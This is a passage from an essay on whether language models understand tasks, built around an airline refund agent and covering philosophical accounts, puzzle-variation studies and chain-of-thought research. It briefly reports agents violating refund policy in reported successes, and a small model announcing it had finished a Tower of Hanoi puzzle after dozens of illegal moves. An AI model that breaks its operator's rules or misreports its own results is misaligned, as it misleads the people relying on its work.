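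On the interpretive view, the refund agent understands the policy if people can predict its decisions by assuming that it knows the policy and wants to follow it. For example, they should be able to predict that it will refuse to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket after three days, whether the customer is polite or angry. Cao and colleagues found policy violations in at least 27% of reported successes, so this assumption would often mislead an airline. Someone might predict the agent better by assuming that it wants to please customers and only partly remembers the rules, which still attributes a mind to it.

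### What the words are about

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus thought experiment is the best-known argument that no amount of good conversation would be enough for understanding. In their 2020 paper, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages the small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks for help making a weapon from sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help her because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

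As a prediction about behaviour, this has not held up. A current language model will readily suggest ways to use sticks against a bear, partly because its training text includes far more about bears than two islanders would ever write. But Bender and Koller's main claim concerns meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. In their view, a system that learns only from text has access to the expressions but not to what speakers intend by them. Millière and Buckner connect this to Stevan Harnad's "grounding problem". You can't learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language, because each definition uses other words you don't know.

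Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a similar charge in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model strings words together according to statistics about how words combine, without reference to meaning. A sentence produced this way can be new and still mean nothing to the system that produced it. Examples of new sentences therefore don't refute the charge, though people often offer them because they take the phrase to mean that models only repeat their training text.

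A better answer draws on a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. You can refer to Napoleon without having met him, even if most of what you believe about him is false, because your use of his name goes back through other people's uses to Napoleon. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer to things in the same way if the model counts as part of the community whose texts it learned from. If so, the words "travel insurance" in the refund agent's output refer to travel insurance.

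The main objection is that Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Steffen Koch thinks a model's design substitutes for this intention, since developers build models to continue the patterns of earlier use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to cultural technologies such as libraries, whose contents get their meaning from people.

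Lederman and Mahowald also found a difficulty for their own view. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and make up a name for part of the picture. No earlier speaker has used that name for that part, so the model has no chain of uses to inherit. They suggest that we may attribute an intention to the model if doing so best explains what it does. This is very close to Dennett's position.

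A system can refer to something without understanding much about it. A tourist who repeats "basic economy" after hearing it at the check-in desk refers to a kind of ticket, even if he has no idea how it differs from other tickets. For the refund agent to understand the policy, something inside it must also be about tickets and bookings and affect what it does.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that post-training can give a language model internal states that represent the world. They start from the fact that a representation can be wrong. Suppose flies, and sometimes bees, cause a certain brain state in a frog. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. To explain how it can be mistaken about a bee, many philosophers say that its function is to detect flies, because evolution or learning preserved it for doing that. In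 a language model, pretraining preserves internal states that help to predict text, so their function seems to concern only text. Post-training on human preferences also rewards factual accuracy. An internal state that survives because it makes answers true can have the function of tracking something in the world. Millière and Buckner note that this implies a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world.

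People who compare answers reward what looks accurate to them. If they can't check a refund deadline, they may prefer a confident mistake, and training will preserve whatever produces confident mistakes. Rewards that a program checks are better in this respect. For example, an agent that practises on a simulated airline could receive a reward only if it cancels the right booking. The bookings exist only in the simulation, but Chen and colleagues point out that a system can come to understand a virtual thing by having the right kind of contact with it.

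Another response to the octopus argument is that many words don't get their meaning from things you can point at. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill give the examples of "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", whose meanings come from their connections to other concepts. Text contains a great deal of evidence about such connections, but it is disputed whether a model that learns the statistics of text learns the connections themselves or only an imitation of them. Still, the response works much better for refund policies than for bears, because almost everything there is to know about "basic economy" is how it relates to fees, insurance, cancellation and the other classes of ticket.

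On these accounts, unreliable behaviour is weak evidence against understanding. An agent that approves a refund because it wrongly represents a ticket as insured has made a mistake about insurance, and only a system whose states are about insurance can make such a mistake. If the agent's decisions stayed the same whatever the database contained, that would be much stronger evidence against understanding, because nothing in the agent would be tracking the bookings.

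### Grasping how the rules fit together

Philosophers of human understanding usually start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. Jonathan Kvanvig distinguishes this from knowledge, because a person can know many separate facts about a subject without grasping how they explain and support one another. Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. James Woodward, whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, takes seeing the connections to mean being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

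The cancellation policy is simple enough to show what this involves. Let *E* mean that less than 24 hours have passed since booking, *A* that the airline cancelled the flight, *B* that the ticket is business class, *I* that the customer has insurance, and *R* that her reason is one the insurance covers. Then:

$$\text{may cancel} = E \lor A \lor B \lor (I \land R)$$

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". All five conditions are false for the customer whose plans have changed and who has a three-day-old, uninsured basic economy ticket. An agent that understands the policy should be able to tell her that a business-class ticket would have been enough. It should also see that insurance alone would not have helped, because a change of plans isn't a covered reason. An agent that has only learned to associate insurance with refunds would probably say that insurance would have helped.

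This standard is useful to anyone who has to rely on a model. People want an agent to understand a policy largely so that it can handle cases they didn't foresee, and questions about what would have happened test that ability.

But a small version of Blockhead could answer every "what if" question about these conditions. Five true-or-false conditions give only 32 combinations, so a table with 32 rows would be enough, and the policy forbids cancellation in just three of them. The defender can reply by changing the rules. Suppose the airline announces that gold members now have 48 hours instead of 24. Someone who grasps the policy can work out which decisions change, but somebody would have to rewrite the table. Explanations also help to tell understanding from lookup, because a program that compared rows to find which condition made the difference would already be doing more than looking up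 an answer.

Mitchell and Krakauer give a psychological version of this account. They think human understanding consists of concepts, meaning internal models of how things in the world cause one another. Such models are compact, and people can build them from little data. In astronomy, Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with a complicated arrangement of circles moving on circles, Kepler replaced it with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Good causal models let people predict, generalise, imagine alternatives, test ideas by intervening, and explain what they know to others. In 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer said that language models lacked these abilities apart from "limited sparks". That judgement needs revising for reasoning models, which can generalise well enough to solve competition problems and can change an approach that fails.

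Their warning about tests holds up better. BERT, a language model from 2018, came close to human accuracy on a test of everyday arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fitted the argument. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the data so that these cues no longer worked, BERT did about as well as random guessing. Today's models are far more capable, but also far better at picking up correlations, including ones that no person would notice.

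A similar objection applies to using explanation as a criterion. A person who explains the refund policy clearly has usually understood it, because people have few other ways to produce a good explanation. But a language model has been trained on an enormous number of explanations, so it might explain the insurance rule very well and then decide the case on some other basis. Its explanation is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding unless its decisions agree with what it explained.

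Mitchell and Krakauer also leave room for a kind of understanding that isn't like ours. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly accurate but doesn't seem to use the compact causal concepts that people do. They ask whether it would still make sense to call a huge set of correlations spurious if it gave right answers wherever anyone tried it. It probably wouldn't. If a refund agent also handles the rewritten rules and the odd exceptions, an airline has little reason to care whether the agent's concepts resemble a clerk's.

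Failures matter more on this account than on any other. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and we would hesitate to say that she understands it. The pattern of an agent's failures matters as well as their number. If it occasionally loses track of the booking date in a very long conversation, the problem may be its memory. If it keeps approving refunds on expensive tickets whatever the rules are, it has probably learned something about prices but very little about the policy.

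### Whether understanding needs experience

Someone could accept all of this and still think that understanding requires experience. A language model can use the word "tickle" correctly, but it has no body and has never been tickled. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't yet had the experiences that understanding love requires, not that she is misusing the word. Experience may even help us understand facts. You can read that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn seems to give you a better grasp of it.

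If understanding always requires conscious experience, current language models probably don't understand anything. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that these models are unlikely to be conscious, although in one survey 67% of American adults attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. Many of the experts think the models lack features that leading theories of consciousness require, such as feedback loops that maintain an internal state. Developers might add those features one day, but biological naturalists think this wouldn't help. In their view, consciousness depends on the fine-grained workings of living, metabolising bodies, which silicon chips may be unable to reproduce. If they are right and understanding requires consciousness, no computer we know how to build could understand a task.

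The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Most people have felt sure they followed an argument and then failed to explain it. It also seems possible to understand without the feeling. A clerk who has handled refunds for twenty years may turn one down while thinking about her lunch, and her colleagues would still say she understands the policy. A defender can answer that the clerk is conscious and could bring the rule to mind if someone asked her. That is true, but then her ability to state the rule seems to be what matters, and the other accounts already include that ability.

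A more modest version of the view, which requires experience only for understanding certain things, such as love, grief or pain, is easier to defend. Chen and colleagues suggest that even in these cases, experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps you can form an accurate idea of love only by having loved someone, but once you have the idea, it constitutes your understanding. It would then be an open question whether a system could acquire the idea another way, such as from everything people have written about love.

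People who hold the other three views leave experience out for different reasons. Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside because the subject is too hard, they doubt that the word picks out a single thing, and animal researchers have learned a lot about belief and planning without settling which animals are conscious. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that nobody can observe another system's experience, so nobody can rule it out. Theories of reference explain what a word is about by its history of use, which doesn't depend on what the speaker experiences. Those who define understanding as a grasp of connections can test for it with questions, and a correct answer about the insurance rule is correct whether or not the system felt anything when giving it. Because these views separate understanding from experience, proof that an agent understands the refund policy would not be evidence that it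 is conscious.

If understanding strictly requires experience, the refund agent doesn't understand the policy now, and it still wouldn't after handling a million requests without an error. Whatever its merits as an account of the mind, this view can't help an airline decide whether to use the agent. The modest version is more useful because it separates understanding the policy from understanding the passenger. The agent doesn't have to feel anything to understand the 24-hour rule. But when a passenger cancels because her father has died, the agent might apply the rules perfectly and still not understand what she is going through. That may matter to her, since empathy tends to lose its value for people once they realise an AI generated it.

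### What each view would accept as evidence

| View | What would support the claim that the agent understands the policy | Whether unreliable behaviour would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and interpretation | People can predict its decisions, including in new cases, by assuming that it knows the policy and wants to follow it. | Yes, as regards this policy. It wouldn't show that the agent has no beliefs or goals at all. |
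| Meaning and grounding | It has internal states that track real bookings, affect its decisions, and survived training because they made its answers accurate. | Only weakly, since a system has to represent bookings to be wrong about them. Decisions that ignored the database would count heavily. |
| Grasp of connections | It can say what would have changed a decision and why, and it still decides correctly after the airline rewrites a rule. | Yes, especially if the errors follow superficial features such as the price of the ticket. |
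| Experience or a living body | It is conscious or alive in the required way. No widely accepted test for consciousness exists. | No, and a perfect record wouldn't count in its favour. |

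## Does success survive when a familiar problem is changed?

If an airline's agent understands the refund policy, it should still decide correctly after the airline changes one of the rules. Researchers apply the same idea to puzzles and mathematics by changing a problem that language models already solve and checking whether the models still succeed.

### What a changed problem can show

The answer to the trick question "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" is that they weigh the same. Replacing the metal with copper doesn't change the answer. But if we ask about two kilograms of feathers, the feathers are heavier, and a model that still answers "they weigh the same" has probably recognised the riddle without comparing the weights. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of this question.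 Researchers call such variations counterfactual tasks, and they can greatly lower a model's performance even though they are trivial for people.

The changed question is more informative than the original about whether a model compares weights or just recognises riddles. Suppose we think the two are equally likely, and that a model would pass the original question 95% of the time if it compares weights and 90% of the time if it recognises riddles. A pass then raises the probability that the model compares weights only from 50% to 51%. If the pass rates on the changed question are instead 90% and 20%, a pass raises the probability from 50% to 82%, and a failure lowers it to 11%.

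These numbers depend on the assumption that a model with the right procedure would nearly always pass the changed version. If the change also makes the answer much longer or the question ambiguous, such a model might fail for that reason, and we would learn much less from the failure. Most disputes over changed problems are about this assumption.

The method predates reasoning models. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tried to understand language models through the problem they are trained to solve, predicting text. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is a well-known example in mathematics. Zhao, Tan and colleagues cite it as evidence that irrelevant phrases can significantly reduce a model's accuracy, because the model often works them into its solution. Both studies began with models that developers have long since replaced, so their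 scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reports the most disputed test of this kind. Several of the researchers had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*. They suspected that problems from older mathematics competitions had leaked into models' training data. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggests that the newer problems were easier. The researchers therefore switched to puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and wrote programs to check every move.

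The most famous of these is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the work and adds one move:

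$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023, although the method is the same.

The team used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The team mainly compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answer without a long chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on or off. Each model attempted each size of each puzzle 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

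On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they also wrote out less reasoning, although they were far below the token limit.

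Some of the details are harder to explain than the collapse. Giving the models the full solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, and they still failed at about the same size. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves, but with twelve it made its first mistake before move 50. It solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. They conclude that reasoning models still don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

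### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the results mostly reflected how the experiments were designed. He credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His clearest objection is that the River Crossing tests included impossible puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, and gave models a zero for not solving them.

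Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version, but said their finding still held because the models already failed with three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solvable puzzles only. Gemini had little trouble with two-person boats, the setting in which the models in the original study had failed with three pairs. It also reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which takes almost 200 crossings. So the River Crossing failures came partly from a design error and partly from a weakness of particular models.

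The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone has crossed, and nobody is ever separated from their own agent. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work. A puzzle's size can therefore be a poor measure of its difficulty.

Lawsen's argument about the Tower of Hanoi is weaker. He first suggested that the models ran out of room to write their answers. But at his estimate of 10 tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the 64,000-token limit becomes a problem only at 12 or 13 disks. He acknowledges that the collapse comes well before that, and suggests instead that the models stop writing before they reach the limit. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

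A model that stops early may still be able to continue, so a test should not count stopping as a reasoning failure. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that the models usually wrote an illegal move long before the end, which stopping early can't explain. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by splitting the puzzle into stages. Gemini received the current position, wrote only the next few moves, and started again from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. In most of those runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. With only ten attempts at each size, the exact figures are uncertain, but output length clearly wasn't the whole problem.

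### How small errors add up

Lawsen also pointed out that a long answer can fail even if a model is very accurate at each step. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, mistakes are independent of one another, and the model never corrects them. The chance of solving an *n*-disk puzzle is then

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

With ten disks and 99.9% accuracy per move, this is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

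| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so a model with constant skill would still appear to collapse at some number of disks. A small improvement in accuracy per move would shift that point by several disks.

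Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine kinds of puzzle to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again found high accuracy on small puzzles and sharp drops on larger ones, often of more than 50%. They hypothesized, in line with a common reading of such curves, that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, while pattern matching would fail abruptly. But the formula above, which they also use, predicts an abrupt failure for any solver with a small, constant error rate, including one that follows the right algorithm. They also define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point. Their results show that newer models still fail on large enough puzzles, but we can't infer the cause from the shape of the curve.

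The formula doesn't fully explain Apple's results either. If a model made a mistake about once every 40 moves whatever the number of disks, it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. Its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzle grew, which we wouldn't expect from a system that carries out the same simple procedure at every size.

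Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the mistakes by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under ordinary sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not accumulating errors, because the most probable token can still be wrong and one wrong token can make everything after it wrong.

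The assumption that no errors get corrected is pessimistic, at least in principle. Apple's checker accepted solutions that took a detour, so a model could have recovered from a legal but unhelpful move by undoing it. In practice, models may not detect their errors. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk puzzle by Qwen3-4B, a small model tested without a thinking mode. It made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It made invalid moves for 40 more steps and reported at move 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

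### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen suggested asking for the method, and told several models to write a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, and almost none of the models in Apple's tests could have listed them without error. Nearly all the programs worked, and none needed more than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits that he couldn't afford enough trials for a proper statistical test.

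Shojaee and colleagues reply that solutions to these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data as finished programs, so letting the models use tools would show nothing about whether they understand the puzzles. They cite Searle's Chinese room and compare the models to a student who complains that software could do the integrals in a calculus exam.

They are right about the Tower of Hanoi. The program that solves it is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory. But the reply doesn't apply to a new problem, for which no finished program exists. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests this with randomly generated formulas that are extremely unlikely to appear in any training data.

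Each formula is a list of small terms, and every term is either 0 or 1 for a given example. The formula's output, *y*, is 1 if an odd number of terms are 1. The model receives the first *g* terms and a batch of new examples, and has to find the next term. The examples are chosen so that

$$y = t_1 \oplus t_2 \oplus \dots \oplus t_g \oplus t_{g+1}$$

where the symbol ⊕ stands for this odd-or-even rule. Suppose *y* is 1 and the three known terms are 1, 0 and 1. The known terms contribute an even number of ones, so the unknown term must be 1 for this example. After doing the same for the other examples, the model can work out which term would produce those values.

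The researchers always supplied the correct earlier terms, so the model never had to build on its own previous answers. Accuracy still collapsed as *g* grew, and sooner in smaller models, but not when the models could write and run code. Koplow and colleagues conclude that the models had all the relevant knowledge but had trouble carrying out the computation token by token. A larger *g* means more terms to cancel in every example, so mistakes can still build up within a single step.

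This answers part of Apple's objection. A model that writes a working program for an unfamiliar formula must have represented how the terms combine, or the program would give wrong answers. Doing the sums by hand also tests whether the model can keep many intermediate results straight. Someone who can explain long division and program a computer to do it understands long division, even if she makes mistakes with 50-digit numbers. The calculus student is a different case, because he uses a program that somebody else wrote.

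### Training a model in a world of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch so that they would know exactly what the training data contained. The data came from an artificial setting called DataAlchemy and consisted only of short strings of letters and two operations on them. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate string as a simple chain of thought.

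The models got every string exactly right on combinations of operations they had seen in training. The researchers then trained models on three of the four combinations and tested them on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. These models had practised that operation, but never twice in a row. Only 0.01% of their responses were completely correct. In nearly every case the model wrote the right intermediate steps and then gave the wrong answer.

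Another test produced the opposite result. Models that had seen the operations in only one order were asked to apply them in reverse. Their final answers were always right but their intermediate steps were always wrong, which grading only the final answers would have missed. The models apparently kept using the order they had learned, and their answers were still right because the order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way).

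Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings couldn't handle strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem about the average error on new problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

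The first term on the right is the error on the training examples, and *B* is the largest possible error. Δ measures how much the distribution of test problems differs from that of the training problems. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The last term shrinks as the number of training examples, *n*, grows. The inequality holds with probability 1 − δ.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the experiments do. It puts an upper limit on the error, which guarantees good results when the test data resemble the training data but doesn't imply bad results when they differ. If the two don't overlap at all, the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible error. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would satisfy the inequality, and so would one that had memorised examples.

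The experiments show that a model can write fluent and correct steps without having learned a procedure it can reuse. They are less informative about models trained on trillions of tokens. Training on only a few combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely, whereas commercial models are trained on many procedures combined in many ways. However, Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns when they fine-tuned two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same kind of data. They acknowledge that failures in natural language may be subtler and depend more on the task.

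The failures were also easy to repair. The models quickly learned the new task when the researchers added a small amount of data from it, about one training example in 6,700. Zhao and colleagues see this as more evidence that the models depend on patterns in their data. It also suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed, because so few examples can't have covered many of the possible strings. Similarly, an airline's agent that mishandles a new rule might need only a few examples of it, but somebody first has to notice the mistake.

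### Long chains of logic

Models don't always fail when a task has many steps, though the puzzle results might suggest they do. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on very simple reasoning. The prompts contain rules with random labels, such as "If X₀ then X₁" and "If X₁ then X₂". They then state that X₀ holds and ask whether the last item in the chain is true, false or indeterminate. Most of the models had perfect or near-perfect accuracy through 64 steps. With 128 steps, most still scored at least 95%, and the lowest score was 70%.

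In another part of the test, the chain had five steps and the prompt said an item in the middle was false, although the other rules implied it was true. The benchmark counts "indeterminate" as the right answer. The five smaller instruction-tuned models never gave it. The two larger ones, with 24 and 27 billion weights, scored 0.3% and 0%. Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the best, scored 72.5%.

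Islam and colleagues conclude that contradictions are much harder for models than long chains, but there is a simpler explanation for the instruction-tuned models' scores. The correct answer is "true" for every long-chain question and never "true" when the premises conflict. A model that always answered "true" would therefore score 100% on the long chains and 0% on the contradictions, which is almost exactly what these models scored. They could also write at most 128 tokens, far too few to work through 128 steps. Some made a few mistakes when the prompt contained many irrelevant rules, so those models weren't answering "true" automatically. Still, the long-chain scores are weak evidence that the models followed the chain. Removing one rule from the middle of the chain would be a better test, because the correct answer would change to "indeterminate".

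The result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing. The model answered "indeterminate" to most of the contradictory prompts and was right in all 18 of the 128-step trials that it finished within its token limit, so it evidently could tell the two situations apart. This suggests that a large number of steps alone doesn't make a reasoning model fail when each step is simple and there is only one path to follow.

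The contradiction scores are also weaker evidence against the models than they look. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that "true" is a defensible answer, since anything follows from contradictory premises in classical logic, and that the prompt never told the models to answer "indeterminate" when the rules conflict. An airline might still worry about the same behaviour in its agent, because it would want the agent to point out any contradiction between two paragraphs of the policy before deciding a refund.

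### Problems that nobody had solved

In one respect, unsolved research problems are a better test than altered versions of familiar ones, because their solutions can't be in the training data. Apple's critics can point to several successes. Quanta Magazine describes the "intellectual whiplash" of reading about a complete collapse on simple puzzles and then seeing reasoning models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI succeeded with an open problem in May 2026 and has since claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Koplow and colleagues think such results, along with studies of how models combine what they have learned, suggest that reasoning models can reason to some extent outside their training distribution.

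This is strong evidence that models do more than repeat memorised solutions, but weaker evidence that they do more than interpolate, because a new proof can be an untried combination of familiar techniques. Human mathematicians often work this way too, so a sceptic who says it isn't reasoning would have to explain what mathematicians do differently.

Successes of this kind are also hard to interpret without the number of problems attempted. According to Epoch AI's "Announcing FrontierMath Erdős" (September 2026), a pre-release model solved 2 of 68 unsolved problems in a run with a fixed budget. Mathematicians had failed to solve any of the 68, so the two solutions are impressive, and the 66 failures don't show that the model misunderstood those problems. But someone who read only about the two successes would badly overestimate the model's chance of solving another such problem.

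Research mathematics also leaves more room for error than Apple's puzzles, because a model can try many approaches to a proof and needs only one to work. In the Tower of Hanoi test, one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. A model could therefore find a new proof and still be too unreliable to list 255 moves correctly. An airline agent's work is more like the Tower of Hanoi test, since an incorrect cancellation counts as a failure even if the agent would have got it right on another attempt.

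### From failure to incomprehension

A failed test shows that a model doesn't understand a task only if a model that understood it would have passed. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank use the term "auxiliary task demands" for what a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a model must keep track of the disks as well as know the method. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that a model can fail a test despite having the competence it tests for, or pass without having it. The DataAlchemy models that gave right answers after wrong steps are an example of passing without the competence.

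Blaming an auxiliary demand could excuse any failure, so anyone who does so should predict that the model will succeed once the demand is removed. Researchers have tested several such predictions, with mixed results. Gemini solved River Crossing puzzles when they were solvable, and models that could run code could handle the random formulas. But Gemini still failed the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi when the puzzle was split into short stages, although it had to get every stage right. Supplying the method didn't help the models Apple tested either.

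Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar and needs fewer moves, and supplying the method didn't help there either. This addressed the possible objection that the method couldn't have helped in the earlier test because the models already knew it and struggled only to carry it out. The models' main weakness was therefore probably in carrying out the steps. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and asks for each move and the resulting position, which could let researchers tell a badly chosen move from a mistake about where the disks are.

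It also matters whether we would draw the same conclusion about a person. Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in language models, and people show them too. Many people would accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", but would reject the same argument with dogs in place of roses. Millière and Buckner add that the models were less confident on the problems that took people longer to answer.

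This comparison fits models that are misled by a familiar conclusion, and it may fit the feathers riddle, since people fall for that kind of trick too. It fits the Tower of Hanoi less well. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and someone who lost her place at move 700 could still understand the puzzle. But she would probably notice that she had put a large disk on a small one. If she carried on for another 40 moves and then announced that she had finished, we would have good reason to doubt that she understood the rules.

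## Do the written steps produce the answer?

The small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on strings of letters sometimes gave answers that didn't depend on the steps written before them. There are three separate claims about chains of thought: that writing steps improves a model's answers, that the answers depend on what the steps say, and that the steps accurately report the computation behind the answer. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others, but some researchers conflate them. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did.

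### Why writing things down helps

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives a model a list of a thousand swaps. The ball's position after each swap depends on its position after the one before:

$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, s_i)$$

Here *q* is the ball's position, *s* is a swap, and δ is the rule for updating the position. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer immediately, it can do only that many rounds of work in sequence. It can save rounds by combining neighbouring swaps in parallel and then repeatedly combining the results. But the number of rounds needed still grows with the list and eventually exceeds the number of layers. If the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, it can compute each new token from only the last position and the next swap.

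Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much more a transformer can compute with a given number of written steps.

| Written steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | It can't track the five cups for lists of every length. |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Hardly more, and no specific problem is known where these steps help. |
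| Linear | About 1,000 | It can track the cups, or run any other machine with a fixed number of states. |
| Quadratic | About 1,000,000 | It can work out whether a chain of one-way links connects two points. |
| Any polynomial number | No single figure | It can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. |

The negative results assume that certain classes of problem are different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results apply to a slightly idealised transformer with the best possible weights, which training may not find. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps let a network with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

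This is a good explanation of why writing steps can improve answers. In this explanation, the text stores intermediate results. But the proof doesn't require that a person can read the text, and a private code for the five cup positions would work as well as English.

The refund policy is a much easier problem than the cups, because the model always has the same five conditions to check and combine. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an airline's agent needs its written steps to decide a refund, although they may help in practice.

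### Training on the steps for a different maze

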